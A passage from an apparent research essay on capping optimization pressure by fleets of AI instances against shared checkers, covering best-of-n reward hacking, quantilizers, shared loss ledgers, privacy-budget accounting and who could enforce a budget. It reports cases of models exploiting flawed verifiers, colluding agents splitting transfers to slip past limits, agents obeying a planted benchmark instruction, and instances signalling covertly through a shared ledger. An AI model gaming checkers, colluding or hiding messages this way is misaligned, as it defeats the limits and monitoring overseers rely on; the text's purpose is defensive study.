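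The theory still leaves a wide range for the budget. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, a budget above about 13.3 nats cannot help, while the best construction in the proof stops improving at about 6.7 nats. The larger budget is twice the smaller in nats but allows nearly 800 times as many candidates. The theory therefore gives very little guidance to a budget holder who wants to limit queries.

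### When does exploitation begin?

Some checkers have no turning point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality inevitably improves and then declines for a broad class of search methods. But in *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show that for best-of-n, the outcome depends on how often the checker makes extreme errors. They assume that true quality is bounded and that the score equals true quality plus an independent error.

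If the errors follow a normal distribution, quality keeps improving with more candidates. If large errors are somewhat more common, quality levels off. If they are much more common, quality eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen candidate, or can fall even lower if the score is least reliable for bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also separates steady improvement from reward hacking, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

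A test that averages a scorer's errors over all answers can miss errors among the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, which have very little effect on that average. If two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their results with n candidates differ by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of quality.

Suppose a scorer has a flaw that affects only the top millionth of its scores. In a test with a thousand candidates, the flaw would change the average result by at most 0.1 percent of the range. If a thousand instances each contributed a thousand candidates to one pool, the change could reach 63 percent. A test of one instance at its own limit therefore gives almost no information about what the fleet could do.

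Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. In one of their simulations, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory guaranteed an eventual decline.

Their results on real answers are more encouraging. In public data from several fields with checkable answers, failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. But a small change in the scorer's input can greatly change the number of candidates at which accuracy peaks. In a test with math problems, removing the question from one scorer's input lowered that number from 64 to 4, and by 256 candidates accuracy had fallen 6 points below its peak.

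Results can differ even on the same benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline up to 256 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n selection on GSM8K first improved and then got worse, while a more cautious selection rule kept improving. So we can't tell from the number of queries alone whether a search has gone too far.

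### An expected exploit that did not appear

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, applied much more optimization pressure than usual to a checker and did not see the exploit they expected. Their AI agent designed machine-learning systems and gave reasons for its choices, such as the importance of a certain feature in the data. The checker tested a reason by removing the feature, retraining the system and measuring how much accuracy fell. The score was an average over the stated reasons, so the agent could raise it by stating only a few safe ones.

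Lee and colleagues measured pressure by comparing the checker's contribution to the agent's objective with the normal variation in accuracy. The ratio was 0.007 to 0.089 in their usual setup, and they raised it as high as 63.7, but the agent still did not state significantly fewer reasons. It could state fewer, since the number fell by 18 to 35 percent on four of six tasks when they explained the scoring rule and told it to do so.

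They attribute the absence of the exploit largely to the experiment's design. The agent received no feedback on how many reasons it had given, and it had at most 38 attempts. The ratio measures how much the agent stood to gain from a high score, whereas a fleet's main advantage is its number of attempts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a large fleet would also miss the exploit.

When the agent could query the checker before committing to an answer on a credit-scoring task, the share of reasons that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent, but the score on new data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of the fall may come from a scoring rule that treats small systems differently. Even so, the result supports counting both trial queries and the final proposal against the budget.

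### Comparing a checker with the exact truth

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain decisions made by access-control rules, such as whether to allow or block an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could list every minimal set of facts that justified each decision. The researchers trained the model against several flawed checkers and recorded the true score throughout.

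One checker tested whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite almost everything. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 with this checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact score raised the true score to between 0.838 and 0.905. Several other flaws also left the model worse than it started. A checker that looked only at the decision soon gave nearly every answer full marks, which left the model little to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714. With a checker that was wrong 15 percent of the time about whether the model had cited a fact, the true scores were 0.678 and 0.648. Flaws did little harm when the checker usually ranked explanations in the right order. With one rule missing, for example, the true score reached 0.840 and 0.875.

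Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted the type of failure. Checkers that overrated explanations and often ranked them wrongly led to exploitation, unless they soon gave every answer full marks. Frequent random errors lowered the true score without any sign of exploitation.

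The audit did not predict how bad the exploitation would be. In the original runs, training on the checker that ignored irrelevant facts gave a true score about 0.218 lower than training on the exact score. In ten runs on a second implementation, the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller gap. A similar audit could show a budget holder which checkers need a tight limit, but not how tight the limit should be.

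### Setting a limit without knowing the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization stops helping. That point depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme successes. Measuring this requires a precise statement of the true goal, but developers use a proxy because they don't have one. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, imposed either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

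This is a better argument for having a limit than for any particular limit, because the size of any safety margin is unknown if the breaking point is unknown. Maier and colleagues also judge, without proving it, that harmful overoptimization is a plausible default for general-purpose systems. Failures were rare in Gui and colleagues' data, which is evidence against that judgment, but only for tasks whose answers people can check. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which strong pursuit of a fixed objective provably leads to catastrophe. Under those conditions, limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but setting a budget would require knowing what that amount is.

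A budget holder could instead start from the loss that people are willing to accept. Suppose a trusted decision causes a catastrophe with probability c, the acceptable expected number of catastrophes is L, and instance i is a quantilizer with fraction qᵢ. Adding up the one-decision bounds gives a sufficient condition:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{q_i}\;\le\;\frac{L}{c}.$$

Each decision then has a charge of 1/q, and the budget is L/c. If c is one in ten million and L is 0.01, the budget is 100,000. That allows 10,000 decisions at q = 0.1 or 1,000 at q = 0.01.

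This calculation works only if the harms are separate and the value of c is reliable. Confirming a rate of one in ten million with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million trusted decisions without a catastrophe. If the true rate were ten times as high, the budget would be ten times too large.

Another option is to limit the fleet's pooled search to a size that people have tested against the candidates' true quality. Aouad and colleagues tested up to 8,192 candidates, and Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000. A thousand instances with 16 candidates each would produce 16,000, which is below the higher figure, but a million such instances would produce 16 million, more than 250 times that figure. Testing larger pools requires knowing the candidates' true quality, which is easiest to determine for tasks with exact answers and hardest for open-ended actions with serious consequences.

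A budget based on such tests is valid only for the checker and AI system tested, so it no longer applies when either one changes. It also stops being useful once one instance has shared an exploit with the others, because any number of remaining queries is then unsafe until somebody repairs the checker.

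## How would a shared budget be divided and spent?

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a detailed design for a budget shared by many AI agents, but it keeps a running total of the unrecoverable losses a fleet could cause, not of optimization pressure. An agent could search through a million plans without using any of this budget, as long as it carried out none of them. Sharing either kind of budget raises the same problem, because each agent can stay within its own limit while the total, which no agent can see, becomes dangerous.

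### Reserve, confirm, cancel

In the paper's main example, a company runs fifty purchasing agents and can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. The charge for an order is a cautious estimate of what the company would still lose after refunds and other recovery. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use the 95th percentile of that loss, which in their simulation is 52 percent of the order's value. The charge for a $15,000 order is therefore $7,800.

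Before an agent can place an order, trusted software outside the agent's control reserves the charge. The software checks one ledger for the agent, one for the workflow (the larger job the agent is working on) and one for the tenant (the customer that owns the fleet). The order can go ahead only if its charge c fits within the budget B of every ledger:

$$\text{reserved}+\text{committed}+c\;\le\;B\quad\text{for the agent, the workflow and the tenant.}$$

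If the order goes through, the software confirms the reservation, which then counts as committed spending. If the agent drops the order, the software cancels the reservation and returns the amount to all three ledgers.

The software must check the remaining budget and reserve the charge in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could each see $10,000 left and each place an order with a charge of $7,800. A repeated confirmation must not count twice, and the ledgers must survive a crash. The software classifies each action using evidence such as which tool the agent is calling, so an agent can't lower a charge by describing a final payment as refundable. If the software doesn't recognize an action, it applies the highest charge among the types that could match.

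An optimization budget could use the same three steps, but canceling would have to work differently. A canceled order has had no effect, so its whole charge can be reversed. But an instance that queries the checker about a plan and then drops it has still learned whether the plan would pass. The ledger could release the divergence reserved for the action, but the query would still have to count against the budget.

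### What happened in the simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the company's day 300 times, in 1,000 steps each. Each agent normally had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order at each step, but an alert about a supplier's prices raised that to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. The fleet would therefore propose about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day. Each agent could spend at most $50,000 per order, and there was a limit on how often it could buy. The company recovered 75 percent of an order's value on average.

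With only these local limits, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared ledger, they never exceeded it. The researchers then changed the size of the fleet but kept the tolerance at $250,000:

| Agents | Average loss with local limits | Average loss with the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | about 0.48 times the tolerance |
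| 50 | 2.4 times | about 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

The 48-fold figure is mostly arithmetic. Each agent adds about $12,000 of loss, so a thousand agents lose twenty times as much as fifty. The 0.48 is also arithmetic, because a full ledger holds charges of 52 percent of each order's value, while actual losses average 25 percent. The simulation is still useful because it shows that a large overdraft can build up without any agent breaking a rule.

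The result depends on agents reacting to the same event in the same way, and some evidence suggests they do. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent took the same external action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48 percent. Benchmark records can't show how often such shared triggers occur in ordinary business.

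The shared ledger also limited a deliberate attack. Colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into transfers small enough to pass the local limits. Those limits let the full amount through, but the ledger admitted only $459,000. Splitting the money more finely didn't change that total, because the ledger's charge depends on the value transferred, not the number of transfers. A count of queries to a checker also resists splitting, because dividing a search among more instances doesn't reduce the total number of queries.

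Stopping the fleet once losses reached the tolerance worked less well, because by then the orders had already gone through. Total losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance even when the software detected each loss immediately, and reached 2.2 times the tolerance with a delay of 50 steps.

### Wrong prices, correlated losses and late detection

The ledger guarantees only that the sum of the charges stays within the budget. If the charges are too low, the real losses can exceed the tolerance while the ledger still shows room. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways in which this could happen:

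| Problem | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges at half their correct value | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers priced as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, with charges corrected after 5 steps | 39% |
| The same event, with charges corrected after 10 steps | no better than without correction |

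In the third case, the average loss rises to 75 percent of an order's value while the charge stays at 52 percent. The average loss from a full ledger exceeds the tolerance if crisis orders account for more than about 54 percent of the charges. Late correction fails because the ledger fills quickly. The fleet proposes about 25 orders in the first ten steps of the alert, and even an empty ledger has room for only about 32 orders of $15,000.

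Charges that are too high also cause problems, but visible ones. At four times the correct charge, the fleet carried out only 5 percent of its proposed work, measured by value. The researchers therefore recommend erring on the high side.

A percentile is a poor basis for charging for the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of two actions has an independent 4 percent chance of losing $1 million. The 95th-percentile loss is zero for each action, so the ledger would charge nothing for either. But the chance that at least one loses money is 7.8 percent, so the 95th-percentile loss for the pair is $1 million. The ledger would also charge nothing for a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that percentiles don't add up properly and point to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as a measure that avoids this problem.

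In a fleet with one checker, correlated errors would be normal. As soon as one instance shares an exploit, every other instance's next action becomes riskier. A ledger that raised its charges only after several harmful actions would be too late, like the purchasing ledger that reacted ten steps late.

### The work a budget refuses

Keeping losses within the tolerance meant holding back many orders. With a budget equal to the tolerance, the ledger admitted all routine orders before the alert but only 14 percent of orders during it. After the alert, even routine orders had to wait until the budget was replenished. A budget half that size still admitted 93 percent of routine orders. A budget twice the tolerance admitted more orders during the alert, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in 33 percent of runs.

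Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried two ways to resume work. When they renewed the budget at the start of each of three periods, the ledger admitted 72 percent of a long series of orders. They also let an outside authority approve up to 50 exceptions per period, which restored 93 percent of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure. The study doesn't count approved exposure as an overdraft, so it could take actual losses above the original tolerance.

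Renewing a budget regularly makes sense for a company that can absorb a certain amount of loss every day. It would be better to renew an optimization budget only after somebody has repaired the checker, because the instances keep what they have learned about its flaws.

The simulation probably overstates how much work is refused, because it leaves out refunds. It probably also overstates safety, because the researchers set the prices themselves instead of having the system learn them. It does not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and canceling, so the evidence for the shared total is stronger than the evidence for that cycle.

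### Fixed shares, common pools and nested budgets

If the charges are right, the total budget limits the harm no matter how the budget holder divides it. The division mainly determines which work gets done and who can block it.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | No instance can use up another's share | Unused shares go to waste |
| Common pool | Any instance can use what is left | A few instances can drain it |
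| Nested budgets | Each group is protected, and groups can still share | Somebody has to choose the groups and quotas |
| Price on risk | Risk goes where it seems most valuable | Instances may overstate its value |

Fixed shares can be very wasteful. If the company divided its $250,000 equally among fifty agents, each would have $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600. The median order in the simulation is about $15,000, so an agent would have to turn down a typical order even if no other agent had bought anything.

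In a common pool, the first agents to act can take everything. Two of the simulation's remedies limit this. With a cap of 5 percent of the budget per agent, colluding agents could move $200,000 instead of $459,000. The caps for fifty agents add up to two and a half times the budget, so an agent can use budget that others leave, but the company still needs the tenant ledger. In another test, a rogue workflow used so much of the common pool that a neighboring workflow completed only 48 percent of its work. With a workflow sub-budget of 60 percent of the total, the neighbor completed 89 percent.

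Web browsers face a similar problem with parties that don't trust each other. A draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lets advertisers measure whether an ad led to a purchase while limiting what they learn about each user. Under an earlier draft, the browser mainly relied on a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate budgets can fail even if the advertisers never collude. One advertiser's results may affect which ads a user sees, and therefore what another advertiser can learn from that user's data. The extra loss of privacy can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

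A common budget fixes this but is easy to use up, because anyone can register more web addresses. In one of the paper's examples, the total budget is 4 units and each advertiser may use 0.5, so eight fake advertisers could exhaust it after one visit. Tholoniat and colleagues add quotas for sites that show ads and sites that record purchases, and limit how many new sites can open a quota after one user action. The browser deducts each charge from all the relevant budgets or from none. An attacker then needs many real user actions, not just many addresses, to use up the total. The draft standard has adopted this design.

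AI instances are easy to copy, so if each one received its own share, the total budget would grow with the number of instances. Assigning quotas by name would let one agent collect several by using several names. A quota would be safer if it were tied to something harder to copy, such as a paying customer or a task that a person has approved.

Even a well-divided common budget can leak information. In another of the proofs by Tholoniat and colleagues, several parties ask a follow-up question only if a first result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the result is high, so a newcomer can learn something from a refused request. Isolated AI instances could communicate this way, with one spending heavily or holding back and another checking whether the ledger accepts its requests.

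### Putting a price on risk

Some agents gain much more than others from a little extra risk. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) describes two aircraft fighting a forest fire, a tanker that drops water and a second plane that watches the fire. Both work better at low altitude, where flying is riskier, but the tanker gains more, so it should take more of the permitted risk.

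Their method starts from Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If Fᵢ is a failure by aircraft i and S is the permitted chance of mission failure, it is enough to choose individual limits Δᵢ that add up to no more than S:

$$\Pr\Big[\bigcup_i F_i\Big]\le\sum_i\Pr[F_i]\le\sum_i\Delta_i\le S.$$

This holds even if the failures are correlated. A program then announces a price p for risk, and each aircraft picks the Δᵢ that minimizes its own operating cost plus the price it pays:

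$$\min_{\Delta_i}\;J_i(\Delta_i)+p\,\Delta_i.$$

The program raises the price of risk if the aircraft together demand more than S, the total permitted risk, and lowers it if they demand less. Suppose each doubling of permitted risk saves the tanker three times as much as it saves the other aircraft. The tanker then demands three times as much risk at any price. If S is 0.1 percent, the price settles where the tanker gets 0.075 percent and the other aircraft 0.025 percent.

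Ono and Williams compared this market with a single central calculation. In the largest test, which had only eight agents, the market took 37.5 seconds on average and the central calculation took 318.5, not counting communication delays. An ordinary version of the market that changed the price in proportion to excess demand took 797.8 seconds, so much of the gain came from a better way of searching for the price. The method assumes that no agent tries to influence the price and that the agents' plans don't constrain each other.

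Dividing an optimization budget through a market would be risky. An instance that has found an exploit expects a very high score, so it would bid the most for permission to use the exploit. Giving one large allowance to the highest of a thousand bidders would be a best-of-1,000 selection, and could favor the checker's errors.

Software can also price individual actions without a market. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a scheme in which software quotes a price for each action and sets aside part of a limited reserve before letting the action proceed. Chen tried it in four settings, including database changes and airline bookings. The reserve needed to permit half of the agents' consequential actions varied 22-fold between settings, so a budget that works for one kind of work may be far too small or too large for another. In a live test, three AI models also differed in how many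 new proposals they submitted after a refusal. With an optimization budget, each new proposal could be another query to the checker.

### Budgets for spending that depends on results

An instance often can't know in advance how much it will need to search, because it may look at the first results before deciding whether to stop, continue or search harder. Statisticians have studied this problem in differential privacy. A query has a privacy loss of at most ε if changing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

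*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to track privacy loss when an analyst chooses each query and its privacy parameter ε after seeing earlier answers. A privacy filter stops the analyst before the total loss can exceed a fixed budget. A privacy odometer gives a running upper limit on the loss so far, with no budget set in advance. A global optimization budget would need a filter, because an odometer can show that the fleet has exceeded the budget but can't prevent it.

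The simplest filter adds up the values of ε, and Rogers and colleagues prove that this remains valid however the analyst chooses them. But the sum is often much larger than the likely loss. If the analyst fixes k queries with the same ε in advance, the total loss is, except with a small probability δ, at most

$$\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,k+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\log(1/\delta)}.$$

For 10,000 queries with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the plain sum is 100 and this formula gives 6.3. The formula's result is smaller because the loss on each query can be positive or negative, so most of the losses cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of k.

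The formula can fail if the analyst decides when to stop, because an analyst who watches the running loss can stop when it happens to be unusually high. The final loss is then no longer typical of a fixed number of queries. Rogers and colleagues construct a filter that allows for this and keeps the square-root saving, with somewhat larger constants. An odometer's limit is slightly looser because it must hold at every point where the analyst might stop.

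More precise accounting can make adaptive spending harder. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that track the full distribution of possible losses instead of one number per query. Under this accounting, an analyst who chooses queries based on earlier answers can exceed the budget even when every sequence of queries they might follow fits within it, a problem that simply adding up ε avoids. For a broad class of queries, the excess grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

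### Many searches at once

The instances in a fleet don't wait for each other to finish. In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan and Wang (2021) consider an analyst who holds several conversations with private databases at once and can use an answer from one to choose a question in another. The privacy losses still add up in the usual way, so fifty conversations with an ε of 0.02 each have a total of at most 1, however the analyst switches between them. The square-root saving also still applies, provided that each conversation stays strictly within its ε.

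Vadhan and Wang had only a weaker result for systems that may exceed their ε with a small probability. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, report that later work by Lyu and by Vadhan and Zhang proved the stronger result for these systems too. Haney and colleagues also prove that the usual filters and odometers still work when an analyst runs conversations concurrently and chooses the privacy losses along the way.

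These results apply most directly to a checker that answers queries privately, such as one based on Thresholdout. The whole fleet can then be treated as one analyst, so the guarantee still holds if the instances share everything they learn from the checker. The guarantee limits how much they can learn about the checker's hidden test data, but it doesn't make an exploit safe once they have found it.

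### Why a quantilizer gets no square-root saving

The following comparison between privacy budgets and quantilizers is new and does not come from the privacy papers. A quantilizer also has a limited log ratio, which is at most log(1/q) relative to the trusted distribution. Let each instance choose its qᵢ after seeing everything that has happened so far, and let the ledger refuse any choice that would take the sum above a budget B. For every possible sequence of actions,

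$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_k)}{P(a_1,\dots,a_k)}\le\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{q_i}=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{1}{q_i}\Big)\le e^{B}.$$

The expected harm is therefore at most e^B times what it would be under trusted behavior, even when the harm depends on every action in the fleet. An instance with no budget left can still sample from the trusted distribution without any selection, which uses no budget because log 1 is zero. As before, the trusted distribution must not already include the exploit as a result of training on a message.

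This guarantee is strong but restrictive. To limit the increase in risk to a factor of ten, the whole fleet would have to share 2.3 nats, which is enough for one decision at q = 0.1 or a hundred at about q = 0.98 each.

A quantilizer doesn't qualify for the square-root saving. Its log ratio is exactly log(1/q) for every action it can take, except possibly one at the cutoff that falls only partly within the best fraction. Since log(1/q) is never negative, these log ratios don't cancel out across decisions. If 10,000 decisions each have a log ratio of 0.01, which corresponds to a q of about 0.99, the total is always 100 nats. The privacy formula gave 6.3 for the same number of steps and the same maximum.

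Regehr and colleagues mention a case in which one distribution always gives 0 and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the first distribution is the true one, the log ratio is always log 2, as it is for a quantilizer that keeps the better of two equally likely actions. They exclude such cases from one of their main theorems because nobody uses them in practice for privacy, but they are the normal case for a quantilizer.

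Best-of-n selection does only a little better. If no two candidates are the same, the log ratio for n = 16 is at most 2.8 nats and averages 1.8. Over a thousand independent decisions, the total would usually be within about 60 nats of 1,835. The maximum is 2,773. Random variation keeps the total about a third below that maximum, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

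A softer rule could get the full saving. Suppose an agent makes each action in the better half of the trusted distribution 1 percent more likely and each action in the worse half 1 percent less likely. Its log ratio is then about 0.01 or −0.01, as in the privacy example. Its choices rank on average a quarter of a percentile point higher than trusted choices, compared with half a point for a quantilizer with q = 0.99. Over 10,000 decisions, its divergence is about 0.5 nats, compared with about 100 for the quantilizer.

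The saving holds except with probability δ, and a very rare catastrophe could fall entirely within that exception. However, reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the limit on the total log ratio only from 6.3 to 8.4. The larger restriction is that the saving requires weak selection. If the log ratio for each decision can range from −2.3 to 2.3, the average alone can reach 1.9 nats per decision, so the total can grow almost as fast as it does for a 0.1-quantilizer.

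## Who would hold the budget and enforce it?

Dividing a budget works only if somebody can see the whole fleet and refuse a decision before an instance acts on it. That holder should also have little to gain from a loose limit. No obvious candidate meets all these conditions:

| Candidate | Which instances can it see? | Can it refuse a decision beforehand? | Interest in a loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|
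| Customer's own software | Only that customer's | Yes, if every action passes through it | Strong: the customer gains from better plans and bears only part of the harm |
| AI developer | Those on its own servers, for all customers | Yes | Strong: it sells usage |
| Operator of the checker | All that send it proposals, whoever runs them | Yes, unless users have their own copies | Depends on how it earns its money |
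| Cloud provider | Those on its machines, mainly as computation | Only crudely, by stopping whole jobs | Strong: it sells computing time |
| Regulator | Those that companies report | Rarely, because it is too slow | Weaker, but companies can lobby it |

These judgments follow from each candidate's position, since nobody is known to have tried any of them in the role.

The purchasing ledger that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated is an example of a customer's own software. It is close to each decision and has good information about what an order is for. But it covers only one company, and ten thousand companies with well-kept ledgers could together still make a shared checker unreliable.

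An AI developer can add up searches across its customers. It can no longer track instances when it releases a model for others to run, or when its agents move work to outside machines, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A developer may also be reluctant to stop its own work. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test run did not have to stop, even though the agents in the run were using a message board.

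The checker's operator is best placed to track the total amount of searching, because every proposal has to go through the checker. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's program included a common platform to maintain world models and check proofs. AI systems would submit their outputs and revise them until they passed. This is convenient, but it is also a search that adapts to the checker's answers, and only the operator would see all the failed attempts. An operator that charged for each query would profit from more searching, so a fixed fee would be safer.

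A cloud provider can see some activity that developers can't, such as customers running downloaded models. But it usually can't tell a search for exploits from any other heavy computation, and a customer can split the work between providers.

A regulator could set one total for everybody and demand records from the other parties that might hold the budget. It could not review millions of decisions as they happen, so it would have to make a faster party refuse any that would exceed the budget.

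### Two firms and one public world model

Suppose two competing power companies use AI to schedule large batteries, and both check their plans against the same public model of the grid. Each runs its own copy, so neither its rival nor the model's maintainers can see how many plans it tries. One plan in a million exploits an error in the model. A company that finds such a plan carries it out and causes a $1 billion blackout. Each company bears a quarter of the cost, and everyone else bears the other half.

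More search also finds better ordinary plans, with diminishing returns. Let a firm that tries n plans gain $5 million × log n, or about $3.5 million for each doubling. Each extra plan adds about $1,000 to the expected cost of a blackout, but only $250 of that falls on the firm. The best number of plans is the one at which the gain from one more equals its cost:

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{n}=1{,}000\;\Rightarrow\;n=5{,}000,\qquad \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{n}=250\;\Rightarrow\;n=20{,}000.$$

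The first result includes the harm to everybody, and the second includes only the firm's own share of it. The table compares the outcomes with what happens when both firms try 5,000 plans.

| Plans tried by A and B | Chance of a blackout | Change for A | Change for B | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 and 5,000 | 2.5% | +$3.2 million | −$3.7 million | −$7.4 million |
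| 20,000 and 20,000 | 3.9% | −$0.4 million | −$0.4 million | −$14.6 million |

Each firm does better by trying 20,000 plans, whatever its rival does. But if both do so, both end up slightly worse off than if they had held back, and the public loses far more. The firms could promise each other to stop at 5,000, but neither could check that the other had done so. A firm also has little reason to report an error it notices, because a repair would give its rival the benefit of the search without doing the work.

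A fee of $750 per plan would raise each firm's cost per plan to the full $1,000 and cut its search back to 5,000 plans. But someone would have to count the plans, and set the fee without knowing how common the exploits were. The problem gets worse with more firms. If ten firms each bore 5 percent of the harm, the full cost of a plan would be twenty times a firm's own share, instead of four times.

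Restraint is easier when it benefits those who practice it. Dalrymple's thesis includes a simplified model of powerful players deciding whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In the model, cooperation is rational if the process takes less than about 15 years and the restricted systems deliver more than about 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI during that time. The battery companies lack this incentive, because each gains by searching more even when its rival holds back.

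### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared error

An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this protection fails for AI agents built on the same model. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing for themselves in a preliminary paper. They write the harm from agent k as

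$$L_k=a_kJ+\xi_k.$$

Here J is a shock common to the whole fleet, which has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The exposures aₖ average one, and ξₖ is the agent's own independent harm, with mean μ. To measure the risk of bad outcomes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average over the worst fraction 1 − τ of cases. If p is no larger than 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

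$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau}+\mu.$$

If M is 100, p is 1 percent and μ is 1, the formula gives 21 for the worst 5 percent of cases, while the average harm across all cases is 2. Adding agents does not bring the figure below 21, but without the common shock it would fall toward 1. These are harms per agent, so the fleet's total harm still grows with its size.

An error in a shared checker can act as this kind of shock, because once one instance finds an exploit, the others can use it too. This extends the published result by making the probability p depend on how much the fleet searches. With the chances from the battery example, p is about 1 percent and the expected shortfall is about 21 when the two firms try 10,000 plans in total. At 40,000 plans, p is 3.9 percent and the expected shortfall is about 79. A budget that capped the total at 10,000 plans would therefore reduce a risk that a larger fleet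 cannot dilute.

The mathematics is sound and closely follows established models of loan portfolios, in which a recession hits many borrowers at once. But Nagaraj and Lee assume the common shock and chose their numbers only for illustration, so the paper gives no evidence about how often such shocks happen to real fleets.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and later detection can't lower this minimum risk when the harm can't be undone. This follows largely from their assumption that detection comes after the harmful action. It still matters for choosing who holds the budget, because a regulator that reads a total at the end of the day can only detect a harmful action after it happens, while a checker can prevent one by refusing a query.

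They recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model. The same reasoning counts against using one checker for everyone. If several checkers were built independently, one might catch an exploit that another missed, but no operator would see all of the fleet's searches. A single operator could count the searches more accurately, but its mistakes would affect everyone.

Using different models may not be enough if agents copy one another. In a second version of the analysis, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.8 in a crisis, every agent's multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5, even if no two agents share a model. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information 61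 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for financial professionals. But the models began to follow the crowd when they were told to maximize profit and copying was profitable.

Their analysis of how harm spreads also shows that a budget holder who sees only part of the system could miss an outbreak. Suppose each compromised agent passes the problem to an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and 0.5 others by persuading them in messages. With either route alone, the outbreak would die out, because each agent would compromise fewer than one other on average. With both routes, the average is 1.3, and the outbreak can reach about 42 percent of a large fleet. A cloud provider watching only the tools and a developer reading only the messages could each correctly report that their own part looked safe.

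### Brokers must refuse orders in advance

US securities law already requires private companies to refuse fast automated decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned about brokers that let customers send orders directly to an exchange without checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

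The rule requires a broker to set a total credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. The broker's systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a limit before the order reaches an exchange. The SEC requires brokers to count orders as customers enter them, and rejected one commenter's proposal to count only completed trades. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a tested model shows that the order is unlikely to go through.

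A broker can also divide a customer's limit between exchanges. A $1 million limit across five exchanges could become $200,000 at each. The broker cannot raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has left some unused at another. This keeps the total within the limit without a common ledger, but it wastes whatever the customer leaves unused at each exchange.

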